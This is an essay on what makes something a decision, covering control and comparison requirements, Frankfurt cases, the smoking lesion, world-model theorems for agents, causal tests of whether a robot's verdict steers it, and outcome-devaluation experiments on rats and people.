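Changing one's mind is often a sign of good control. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to swim on Friday, reads on Wednesday that the pool is closed, and drops the plan. She made a decision, and it guided her until she had a reason to replace it. *Receptivity and the Will* argues that the difficult skill is to reopen deliberation when, and only when, one's earlier judgement or intention turns out to be untrustworthy. A dieter who reconsiders his diet outside every cake shop is bad at this, but he also made a decision, although it lasts only until the next shop. The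 control requirement should therefore apply only while a decision stands, and shouldn't demand that the decision last until the act.

Weakness of will is a harder case for the usual wording of the control requirement. Suppose Cohen's millionaire concludes she ought to give away 10% of her income, but she wants a boat and settles on 2%. Most people would say she decided to give 2%. If the requirement were that her judgement about what is best must determine her choice, it would imply that she made no decision, which seems wrong.

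To allow for ties, Chevarie-Cossette suggests that the efficacy condition might refer to the option a person has chosen instead of the one she judges best. This change also works for the millionaire. She thought about what the boat would be like and what the charity would do with the money, and her evaluation ended with her selecting 2%, although she ranked 10% higher. The change may not work for the party guest with the peanuts. If his hand goes to the bowl while he is explaining why he should stop, he has not selected the next peanut through any evaluation.

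If this repair counts whatever a person ends up doing as what she selected, then every act is under control and no act could fail the requirement. We would need some evidence of what she selected other than the act itself, such as what she told her accountant to do before any money moved.

### The climber and the backup controller

An evaluation can cause the act it favours without controlling it. In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His wish caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this kind of link between a wish and an act a *deviant causal chain*.

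The climber in this story may never have reached a verdict, in which case he fails the control requirement because he has no verdict to control his act. If he instead decides to let go, and his horror at the decision loosens his hands before he can act on it, he has made a decision but not carried it out. Chevarie-Cossette has a milder example in which an eccentric dean promises to offer a man a job if the man deliberates about whether to accept it. The deliberation gets him the offer because it meets the dean's condition, not because of any conclusion he reaches.

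Davidson despaired of stating in general terms the right kind of causal route. Part of the answer seems to be that the details of the decision must shape the details of the act. Even if the climber had decided to let go with his left hand first, or after counting to three, his panic would still have loosened both hands at once. Adams and Mele's account of trying adds that an intention normally sustains an attempt as well as starting it. The intention to let go would keep the climber's fingers opening until the rope was free and make him pull harder if it caught on his glove, whereas panic would do neither.

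A decision can still control an act by an unusual route. If an implant read a paralysed climber's decisions and moved his hands accordingly, most people would accept that he controlled them. It is less clear whether he would control them if a friend read the decisions and moved his hands for him, because the friend could refuse. Sensitivity to detail therefore deals with the nervous climber but doesn't fully solve Davidson's problem.

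Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example raises the opposite difficulty. In a common version, Jones is thinking about killing someone, and Black, who wants the victim dead, is monitoring Jones's brain. If Jones showed any sign of deciding against the murder, Black would make him decide to commit it. But Jones decides on the murder for his own reasons and carries it out, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt used the case to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise.

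Control can't require that a different verdict would have led to a different act, because Jones's deliberation controlled what he did even though the victim would have died anyway. Similarly, a driver who brakes in time for a red light has stopped the car, even if an automatic braking system would have stopped it a second later. Neither Jones nor Betty would have acted differently after judging differently. But the neuroscientists actually interfere with Betty, whereas Black does nothing to Jones, so what Black would have done plays no part in how Jones's deliberation led to the murder. Cohen has his neuroscientists intervene in every case to keep Betty's situation distinct from Frankfurt's.

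### The smoking lesion

Decision theorists also discuss a cause that may or may not bypass deliberation, in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, and the two go together only because one gene tends to produce both. (The name comes from a version in which the hidden cause is a lesion.) Sam enjoys smoking and doesn't know whether he has the gene. Should he smoke?

Suppose smoking is worth 10 to Sam and cancer −100, and that everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does. Suppose also that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the gene. *Evidential* and *causal* decision theory, which correspond to the two ways of calculating in Newcomb's problem, disagree here too. In evidential decision theory, the probability of the gene varies with the act. Smoking is then worth 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70 and not smoking −0.2 × 100 = −20, so Sam should abstain. In causal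 decision theory, the probability is the same for both acts, because smoking can't give him the gene. If that probability is *g*, smoking is worth 10 − 100*g* and abstaining −100*g*, so smoking is better by 10 whatever *g* is. Many philosophers take the example to show that evidential decision theory gives bad advice, since abstaining would only give Sam good news about his genes without changing them.

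Whether Sam has a decision to make depends on how the gene produces smoking. If it moves his hand to the packet whatever he concludes, he has nothing to decide. He can predict whether he will smoke, but working out the two values can't determine whether he does. It would therefore be odd to blame either theory for advising him badly.

If the gene works through Sam's desires instead, his deliberation is part of how it affects his choice, and he can notice how much he craves a cigarette. The philosopher Ellery Eells used this point in the early 1980s to defend evidential decision theory, in what became known as the "tickle" defence. He held that a rational agent knows his own beliefs and desires, and that the gene can influence his choice only through them. Suppose that 90% of people with a craving as strong as Sam's have the gene, whether or not they go on to smoke. Once Sam has noticed his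 craving, smoking gives him no further evidence about his genes. The evidential value of smoking is now 10 − 90 = −80 and that of abstaining is −90, so he should smoke according to both theories.

Eells's argument is strong for an agent who understands himself well but much weaker for ordinary smokers. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, maintains that even a rational decision-maker need not be certain of her own beliefs and desires. Sam might think his craving comes from boredom. The gene might also affect how he turns desires into choices, for example by making him quicker to give in. His choice would then give him evidence about whether he has it, beyond what he could learn from noticing the craving.

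The possibility that the gene could bypass deliberation only some of the time is more useful for assessing the control requirement. Suppose the gene takes over on three evenings in ten. If Sam resolves to smoke, he certainly will, but if he resolves not to, he has a 0.7 chance of an evening without a cigarette. His deliberation has some influence on how often he smokes over the long run, but he can't simply choose not to smoke on a given evening.

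### What an option is when control can fail

Sam's difficulty is general, because almost any act can fail. Schwarz uses the example of raising one's arms to explain why this matters for decision theory. There is a tiny chance that one's muscles have just stopped working. Dreading paralysis is clearly no reason to raise one's arms, but it would be a reason if raising them were an option, because that option includes having arms that work.

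Brian Hedden argued in 2012 that our options are decisions, not outward acts. A person who decides to raise her arms has taken her option even if her arms don't move. Mullen similarly holds that a person's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make. To cover cases where she is unsure whether she can make a decision, he treats some options as counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if something else were true.

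Schwarz thinks Hedden is on the right track, but that outside facts can prevent an agent from even making a decision. Suppose you are at a junction, and a demon will strike you down the moment he detects that you are about to decide to turn left. You can't decide to turn left, and you may not know that you can't. Hedden holds that the decisions open to an agent don't depend on outside facts she may not know, but he admits that in a case like this she lacks the ability to make the decision. He concludes that decision theory doesn't apply there, and Schwarz is inclined to agree.

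His other objection is that some decisions seem to have no description that is both precise enough to identify them and familiar enough for the person to choose by. An experienced marksman who aims at a distant target can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, and he adjusts it when the wind picks up. "He decides to shoot at the target" fits all of these choices equally well. A description of the exact forces in his joints would distinguish them, but he doesn't know what those forces are.

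Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. A robot's decision module sends a motor command that usually moves it left, but not if the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way. Schwarz proposes that the robot represent each command by an internal label, or "virtual" option, that doesn't describe the command or its effects. The robot learns from experience how likely each option is to lead to a given movement, and revises those probabilities as conditions change.

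Suppose that getting to the left is worth 10 to the robot, staying put is worth nothing, and a second command always takes it to a spot worth 6. If the first command works with probability 0.8, its expected value is 8, so the robot should send it. If the robot then learns that the floor is slippery, which lowers the probability to 0.5, the first command's expected value falls to 5 and the robot should send the second command.

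Schwarz extends this model to people. He calls the inner state that initiates behaviour a decision, whether or not the person is conscious of it, and says its role is to control behaviour in line with what the person believes and wants. This seems the best account of how control can be real but unreliable. The robot fully controls which command it sends, but only partly controls where it ends up. It can still meet the comparison requirement by comparing going left with going right, as long as the comparison includes the chance that the command will fail.

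To get this result, Schwarz restricts decision theory to situations in which the agent has full control over her decisions, which excludes the demon. He concedes that his model has trouble with an agent who merely suspects there is a demon. She surely has a reason to avoid the danger, but if she decides to turn left, no demon stopped her, so the theory gives the danger no weight when it evaluates that decision.

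### What "governs" should mean

People often say that a decider's evaluation must *govern* what it does. This could mean that the verdict actually produced the act, that a different verdict would have led to a different act, or that verdicts of this kind normally produce such acts. These readings give different results across the cases. The last row of the table uses another of Schwarz's demons, which makes you decide to turn left when you are about to decide to turn right, and vice versa.

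| Case | Did the verdict produce the act? | Would the opposite verdict have changed the act? | Do such verdicts normally produce such acts? | Was the act under the verdict's control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, with Black on standby | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Climber who decides to let go and then loses his grip in horror | Yes, by the wrong route | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guest whose hand goes to the peanuts whatever he concludes | No | No | No: they normally produce stopping | No |
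| Traveller whose decisions the demon reverses | Yes, but it was the rejected act | Yes | No | No |

Asking whether deliberation makes a difference to the act is the wrong test, because it wrongly excludes Jones and includes the climber. Requiring only that decisions of a given kind normally lead to the act is too weak, since the climber's decision meets that requirement. Requiring that deliberation actually produce its result comes closest, provided that it does so by the right route and the result is the option that the evaluation selected. The outward act need not follow, as the cases of Benny and the clerk show.

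The most defensible wording is therefore that *an evaluation governs what a system does if the option it selects actually causes the system to set itself to take that option, through a process that would have done the same for a different option had the evaluation selected it and nothing else interfered*. For the outward act to be controlled too, the same process must guide the movement. On this wording, Benny and the horrified climber both make decisions but don't control the outward act, because Benny's arm doesn't move and the climber's hands open for another reason. Jones both decides on the murder and controls it.

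A normal tendency to produce the act still helps us identify what counts as a system setting itself to do something. A motor command is a command to go left because it usually sends the robot left, and it is still that command when the wheels slip.

"Nothing else interfered" is the vaguest part of the wording. Black is separate from Jones, but Sam's gene is in every cell of his body, and someone could object that it is as much a part of him as his judgement is. Interference therefore has to mean influence from outside the process that leads from the verdict to the act. A gene that moves Sam's hand regardless of his verdict counts as interference, even though it is his own. Anyone who tests for control by changing the verdict should first disconnect any backup, because with Black on standby, Jones's verdict would seem to make no difference.

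## What mathematics and causal models can show

The standard mathematical model of comparing options is the calculation of *expected utility*. For each action, an agent multiplies the probability of every possible outcome by its utility, which is a number for how good that outcome would be, and adds up the results:

expected utility of action *a* = Σ (probability of outcome *o* given *a*) × (utility of *o* given *a*)

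The symbol Σ means the sum covers all the outcomes. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) gives the example of someone who can walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8. Exercise is worth 5 to her and getting wet is worth −10, so a wet walk is worth −5 and a dry one 5. The expected utility of walking is therefore 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. Robot 3 makes the same kind of calculation at the fork, with each minute of travel counting as −1.

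Adlam and colleagues set three conditions for agency. An agent must be able to build an internal model of its surroundings, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. The second condition is the comparison requirement, and the third is a strict form of the control requirement. Adlam and colleagues call the expected-utility formula an unrealistic idealisation, because people rarely calculate so precisely, and they require only that an agent be able to pick the best action, not that it always do so.

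Adlam and colleagues mainly argue that a purely quantum system can't meet these conditions, because comparing options requires copying information. To compare walking with taking the bus, an agent has to run its model once for each, so it needs the same information about the weather twice. But an unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly. A rule that turns one input directly into an action needs no copy, so it could run on a quantum system. For quantum systems, then, there is a sharp physical difference between comparing options and following a rule. Ordinary computers copy information freely, and Adlam and colleagues accept that for them the difference may be a matter of degree.

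### Behaving as if options had been compared

Suppose we watch the woman take the bus every wet morning for a year. Her behaviour fits the formula, but it would fit just as well if she took the bus out of habit, or if her doctor had told her to stay dry and she had never thought about it since.

Mathematicians have proved general results of this kind, called representation theorems. The best known is due to Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves *as if* she were maximising expected utility, for some probabilities and utilities. The theorem doesn't imply that she calculates anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that we may be able to assign probabilities and utilities even to an agent that acts entirely at random. For example, if every outcome has the same utility,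 every action is equally good, so a random choice maximises expected utility.

Robot 1 also fits the formula, as long as the painted marker points down the faster road. We could test it by changing the traffic, as in the first example, but a robot whose table has an entry for every situation would pass that test. The usual reply is that no real system could store such a table.

### How large the table has to be

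Suppose the delivery robot checks 20 yes-or-no road conditions before it chooses, ten for each route. Route A takes 10 minutes and Route B takes 14 when all the answers are "no", and each "yes" adds a fixed number of minutes to its route. A lookup table needs an entry for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of answers. A robot that compares the routes only needs to store the two basic times and the 20 delays, and calculate a score for each route. If roadworks add 3 minutes to A, school traffic adds 2 minutes to A and a wet hill adds 4 minutes to B, the scores are 15 and 18, and the robot takes A.

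A table with a million entries takes up only about 131 kilobytes, because each entry records just A or B. An engineer typing one entry a second would need 12 days without a break to fill it. But each further condition doubles the table, whereas the comparing robot only has to store one more number. With 60 conditions, the table would need more than 10¹⁸ entries, or about 144,000 terabytes.

Adlam and colleagues use this kind of growth to argue that lookup tables are infeasible in complex surroundings. They conclude that a system that reliably finds the best action in many situations must contain a structure that predicts the result of each action. They are right about the tables, but I think the conclusion is too strong. A robot could add up the delays on A, subtract the delays on B, and take A if the total is below 4. In the example above, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so it takes A. This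 robot chooses the same road as the comparing robot in all 1,048,576 situations (if ties go to B) and stores only 21 numbers, but it never works out how long either road would take.

The total can fairly be called a comparison if the robot's designer derived the rule from the two travel times, since it measures how much longer A's delays are than B's. But the robot that uses the total still doesn't represent the consequences of taking either road, which matters when the goal changes. If a customer needs a parcel within 17 minutes, the comparing robot can check its two times and find that only A is fast enough. A total of 1 can't show this, because it would be the same if A took 35 minutes and B took 38.

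Adlam and colleagues make a similar point about new goals. A system that only stores answers has to guess from its existing entries, and it may guess poorly if conditions interact in unexpected ways. A change of goal is therefore a better test than more trips with the old one, but it isn't proof, since a designer may have prepared a rule for the new goal as well.

### Comparison done in advance

We can't tell from a table's size who filled it in. Suppose Robot 3 works out both travel times for all 1,048,576 combinations overnight, stores the better road for each, and just looks up the answer when it reaches the fork the next day. It made these comparisons itself, with the program it would otherwise have run at the fork. It seems right to say that it decided overnight and acts on that decision in the morning, much as the clerk decided on Monday to resign on Friday. If somebody then copies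 the table into Robot 2, both robots will look up the same entries and take the same roads, even though Robot 2 has never compared anything.

Whether a system *has decided* is partly a question about the past, so two robots with identical tables can differ in whether they have decided, even though the tables' history makes no difference to where the robots will go. Similarly, two passengers can hold identical tickets when only one of them paid. If a system made the comparison in advance, the comparison counts as its own, and the decision dates from then. If an engineer made the comparison, the robot is carrying out the engineer's decision.

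Training is harder to classify. In *reinforcement learning*, a training program lets a neural network try actions and makes the ones that lead to higher rewards more likely. Suppose a network drives both roads thousands of times in training and ends up taking B whenever it rains. The results from both roads shaped its behaviour, but perhaps no part of the process ever compared them. The program may just have made A less likely after bad trips on A and B more likely after good trips on B.

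If this amounts to a comparison, the training program made it, and that program is usually no longer running when people use the network. The trained network is then more like Robot 2 than like the robot that filled in its own table overnight. It would be different if the network had learned to evaluate both roads afresh on each trip. We can't tell from its choices which of these happened, and the same is true of networks that play chess without search.

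### What capable agents must have learned

Some researchers have tried to prove that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a *world model*, a representation of how its surroundings work and respond to actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says the term's meaning "remains surprisingly ambiguous" and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a world model. The theorems below use the term in roughly this weak sense.

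People often cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) as proof that any good controller must have a model of what it controls. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, object that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state in a fixed way, and that this way of responding could be trivial. They prove a stronger result about agents that keep choosing well after many different changes to their environment. If we knew what such an agent would do after each change, we could reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities behind everything that affects its utility.

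The walk to campus shows how this can work. Suppose the bus is worth 0 and walking is worth 5 − 10*r*, where *r* is the chance of rain. The woman should then walk if *r* is below 0.5. We don't know *r*, but suppose somebody could keep the weather dry on a random fraction *q* of days, and she knew about it. The chance of rain would then be (1 − *q*)*r*. If she switches from the bus to walking when *q* reaches 0.375, then 0.625*r* = 0.5, so *r* = 0.8. Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching points like this one to recover the whole causal model.

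The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. Walking to campus, for example, doesn't make it rain.
- The best policy depends on what the environment is like.
- The agent knows which change has taken place, and it copes with changes to every relevant variable in the environment, including random mixtures of changes.

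The result holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable can change without affecting expected utility. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent's expected utility may fall short of the maximum by a small amount *δ*, the error grows in proportion to *δ*. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to work out a good policy.

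Their first assumption excludes most tasks that take several steps, because each step changes the situation the agent faces next. Richens, Abel and colleagues deal with such tasks by considering new goals instead of new environments. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities of moving between states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always knows which state it is in and doesn't act at random. For every goal that consists of up to *n* sub-goals (with *n* greater than 1), its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. They prove that the agent's policy then determines the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

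√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For example, if *P* is 0.8 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for an agent that can handle 11 sub-goals and at most 0.06 for one that can handle 101. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore have learned more accurate probabilities.

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, suppose a robot gets up an icy ramp on 80% of its attempts. We tell it to press a left button and then make 100 attempts with at most *k* successes, or to press a right button and then make 100 attempts with more than *k*. A capable robot presses right if *k* is 50 and left if *k* is 90. It switches at around 80, so we can estimate its chance of getting up the ramp from the value of *k* at which it switches. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of this method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the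 probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, as long as *δ* is below 0.5. A robot that chose a button by tossing a coin could reach *δ* = 0.5 without knowing anything about the ramp.

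*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average. Suppose pressing the left button succeeds 80% of the time and pressing the right button 20%. A robot that presses the wrong one with probability *w* loses a fraction *w* × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75*w* of the best possible success rate. If it loses no more than 3%, it presses the wrong button at most 4% of the time. Its choices must therefore depend on which button is better, at least in tasks that test this. Nayebi stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must represent differences its tasks never test.

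### Having a model and using it

None of these theorems shows that a capable agent compares options. They apply to the agent's policy regardless of how the agent computes it, so they would also apply to a large enough lookup table. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that the policy contains a world model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". Adlam and colleagues overlook this limit when they take the theorem to indicate that a complex trained network must in effect be *employing* a causal world model.

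Two of the robots at the fork have information about both roads, but neither chooses by comparing them. With a complete table, Robot 2 stores a great deal of information about the traffic, because an observer could work out the delays from the points at which its answer switches from A to B. But it doesn't evaluate either road. Robot 4 has an explicit model of both roads and compares them correctly, then ignores the result and follows the marker.

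Cifuentes similarly notes that, in the proof for agents that can't see everything, the best policy for these goals moves mostly at random after the first step. The only "reasoning" is in choosing which of two goals to pursue, and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Choosing between the goals looks more like a decision than the random movement that follows, but the theorem doesn't establish how the agent chooses, and a stored answer would be enough.

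An agent can also compare options without having learned the kind of model that the theorems describe. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, we can't derive useful limits on the transition probabilities from its policy, even if the policy is optimal. Yet such an agent might still score two actions and always take the better one. Nayebi shows that even a policy that is optimal on all the test goals doesn't generally reveal counterfactuals, such as whether a robot that took road B this morning would have been held up on road A. But to choose a road beforehand, the robot needs only the chance of a hold-up on each.

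The theorems do make it less plausible that an agent only looks up stored answers. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with the number of sub-goals, so an agent that could achieve all of them would very probably have to work out its answers rather than store one for each. But the robot that adds and subtracts delays also works out its answers, so this is only weak evidence of comparison.

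### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more direct test. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would follow a different policy in a world where its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the ice changes so that the two sliding probabilities are swapped, the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose,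 and choosing left gives it a 0.7 chance of getting the cheese. If the mouse learns about the change and starts to choose left, its behaviour depends on what its actions lead to.

The test also checks whether the mouse adapts *because of* the consequences of its choice. If its choice no longer affected where it ended up, moving the cheese should no longer change which way it chose. If moving the cheese still changed its choice, the mouse would be responding for some other reason, perhaps the smell.

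Whether this test detects adaptation in training or at run time depends on what we count as the system. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater somebody has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They also count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The finished policy generally doesn't count, because it no longer adapts. So for an ordinary trained network, the test detects adaptation in training.

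Robot 3 is hard to classify under this scheme. When a traffic report arrives, it changes roads without any retraining. Its policy has adapted if we describe that policy as "take B", but only its action has changed if we describe the policy as "take whichever road is faster according to the report". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related criticism of Kenton and colleagues' method. In the mouse example, the method finds an agent only if the causal model has separate variables for things like the mouse's decision rule and the slipperiness of the ice, although a model without them is essentially the same. The paper also argues for a continuous measure of goal-directedness over a yes-or-no answer.

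To test whether a system adapts at run time, we can freeze everything it has learned, change what its actions lead to, tell it about the change and see what it does. As with the traffic report at the fork, Robot 3 changes roads, and so does Robot 2 if its table has an entry for the new figure, but Robot 1 doesn't. This version of the test shows that a finished system responds to information about consequences, which retraining it couldn't show. But it doesn't show that the system compares those consequences before it acts.

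### Measuring control by the verdict

The control requirement is easier to test, at least if we can find the verdict inside the system. We can set the verdict ourselves and see what the system does. In causal models, do(*X* = *x*) stands for an intervention that forces the variable *X* to take the value *x*. The *average causal effect* of the verdict on taking Route A is

P(takes A | do(verdict = A)) − P(takes A | do(verdict = B))

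where P is the probability over many trips. Suppose a robot takes A on 5% of trips when we force its verdict to B, and on 95% when we force it to A. The effect is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Robot 4 only logs its verdict, and it takes B whichever letter we write in the log, so the effect is 0 − 0 = 0.

To test whether a verdict controls behaviour, we have to force the verdict, not just observe it. Suppose a road crew repaints the marker every morning after reading the same traffic report that Robot 4 uses. The log and the route will agree on every trip, and an observer might well think that the log steers the wheels. But if we change the log by hand after the crew has gone home, the robot still follows the marker.

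We can't infer from a large effect how the system reached its verdict. If Robot 3 tossed a coin instead of comparing the roads, its verdict could still control the wheels perfectly. To test for comparison, we have to intervene earlier, on the scores. Robot 3 normally gives A a score of 16 minutes and B a score of 14. If we change B's score to 18 and leave A's alone, it should switch to A. The satisficing robot, which takes the first road under 20 minutes, never gives B a score, and the robot that adds and subtracts delays doesn't have a separate score for either road. I think this kind of experiment is better evidence of comparison than any theorem about policies.

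An average also may not show what happens on individual trips. The table shows the effect for five machines. One of them has crossed steering wires, so it always takes the road its verdict rejects. Another has a loose connection that crosses the wires on half its trips.

| Machine | Takes A when we force the verdict to A | Takes A when we force the verdict to B | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
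| Robot with slightly unreliable steering | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Robot 4, which only logs its verdict | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot with crossed wires | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| Robot whose wires cross on half its trips | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Robot 3 with a backup that blocks A | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In the robot with crossed wires, the verdict fully determines the route, but the robot always does the opposite of what it selected. A strong effect therefore counts as control only if it is positive. In the robot with the loose connection, the verdict makes a difference on every trip, but the differences cancel out across trips. We would discover this if we could tell which trips had crossed wires and calculate the effect separately for trips with and without them.

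### A backup controller

The last robot in the table is a more serious problem for the measure. Suppose an engineer adds a backup controller to Robot 3 that steers it onto B whenever its verdict is A, perhaps because she is worried about a bridge on A. On an ordinary morning the robot compares 16 minutes with 14, selects B and drives down B. The backup does nothing, and the verdict steers the wheels as it always has. But if we force the verdict to A, the backup takes over and the robot goes down B anyway. The average causal effect is 0, exactly as it is for Robot 4, whose verdict never steers anything. (Frankfurt's case of Jones and Black has the same structure.)

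With a less reliable backup, the measured effect would be above zero but still misleading. If the backup caught nine out of ten attempts to take A, the robot would take A on 10% of trips when we forced the verdict to A and on none when we forced it to B. The effect would be 0.10, the same as in a robot with no backup and a very weak link between verdict and wheels.

The obvious remedy, as in Frankfurt's case, is to switch the backup off before changing the verdict. Robot 3 then takes A when we force its verdict to A and B when we force it to B, so the effect is 1. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding causal links is similar. To test whether one variable directly affects another, it changes the first and holds all variables except these two fixed by intervention. With the backup fixed at "off", the procedure detects the link from verdict to wheels. This works only if the researcher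 knows about the backup and includes it in the model.

Switching the backup off can also give the wrong answer about a particular trip. Suppose the traffic report lowers the expected time for A to 12 minutes. Robot 3 selects A, but the backup steers it onto B. The verdict didn't control the route on that trip, yet repeating the experiment with the backup off still gives an effect of 1. To assess a particular trip, we should hold the backup in the state it was actually in. On the ordinary morning it was idle, so we keep it idle and find an effect of 1, which shows that the verdict controlled the route. After the traffic report it was steering the robot onto B, so we keep it doing that and find an effect of 0, which shows that the verdict didn't control the route.

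All this assumes that we can find the verdict and change it without disturbing anything else. An engineer can look up where a robot's program stores the verdict, but can still make a mistake. If Robot 3 also keeps a log, and someone changes the letter in the log instead of the value that controls the wheels, the effect will be 0 even with no backup installed.

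## Experiments on animals and people

An engineer can read the score a robot gives a road and replace it. Experimenters can't edit a rat's values this way, but they can give the rat an aversion to a food it used to like and then see whether it still works for that food. Psychologists call this *outcome devaluation* and use it to distinguish habits from actions that an animal performs to get a particular outcome.

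### Rats that no longer want the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats had to press a lever for one kind, and the other came whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then made the rats ill after eating, which gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the controls. A second experiment, which alternated the two foods within each session instead of giving them on separate days, had the same result.

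The control group is important because illness alone might make a rat less active, and both groups had been ill. The lever also had to deliver nothing during the test, because if it had delivered the food, the rats could have learned from the taste to stop pressing, without anticipating anything. Instead, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing had produced this food and that this food was now unpleasant.

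The rats' evaluation of the food therefore affected what they did, which is good evidence of control. The evidence of comparison is weaker, because a rat that pressed whenever the food was worth more than some fixed amount would have behaved the same way. Such a rat would resemble the modified Robot 3, which takes the first acceptable road. The rats could have groomed themselves or explored the box instead, but the experiment doesn't show that they compared pressing with either.

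Giving rats two things to do only partly solves this problem. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe experiments from the early 1990s in which Rescorla trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. After he paired one reward with illness, the rats performed the action that had earned it less often. They evidently knew which action led to which reward, but each action could still have had its own threshold.

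A rat that keeps working for a devalued food may also be evaluating the food with an out-of-date value, rather than acting from habit. Balleine and Dickinson had argued in the 1990s that a rat doesn't know a food has become unpleasant until it tastes the food again. In their 2005 paper, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar solution. They made half of the rats ill straight after the session and the other half six hours later, which was too late to create an aversion. In the test the next day, the rats that had become ill straight away did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again between the illness and the test also did less of the first action.

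Long training can make rats insensitive to devaluation. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses in training pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats that had made 500 did not. By the definition used here, the rats with more training had acquired a habit. Nobody could have discovered this just by watching them during training, when the food was still good.

But the amount of training isn't the only thing that matters. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had just drunk some, although individual rats differed. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session, but quickly became insensitive when the appearance of the lever signalled the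 start of each trial. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reports insensitivity at the beginning of training, before a habit would have had time to form.

### Failed attempts to create habits in people

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that long training had the same effect on people as on Adams's rats. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day.

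de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce this effect in five experiments with a total of 304 people. The last two were replications of the 2009 study, in New York and Amsterdam.

| Experiment | People | Outcome | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Avoiding a mild electric shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
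| 1B | 72 | Avoiding a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 2 | 43 | Pictures of coins, worth points | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| 3A | 64 | M&Ms and corn chips | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
| 3B | 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses |

In every experiment, people responded less for an outcome after it had lost its value. In experiment 1A, for example, after the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, participants responded 74% less to the signal for that wrist but only 2% less to the signal for the other. Longer training didn't reliably make people less sensitive to this loss of value. In each of the three experiments with rewards, the data favoured, by a factor of about four, a model in which training made no difference to sensitivity. The two avoidance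 experiments were less conclusive.

This doesn't show that people lack habits. Participants in experiments 3A and 3B kept pressing for the snack they no longer wanted, but longer training didn't make them do so more. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people may form habits in the laboratory but easily override them. The 2009 participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which might have made overriding harder. The new participants also got a daily reminder that they could stop pressing. Three days may also be too short to form a habit, since a diary study found that people took 66 days on average.

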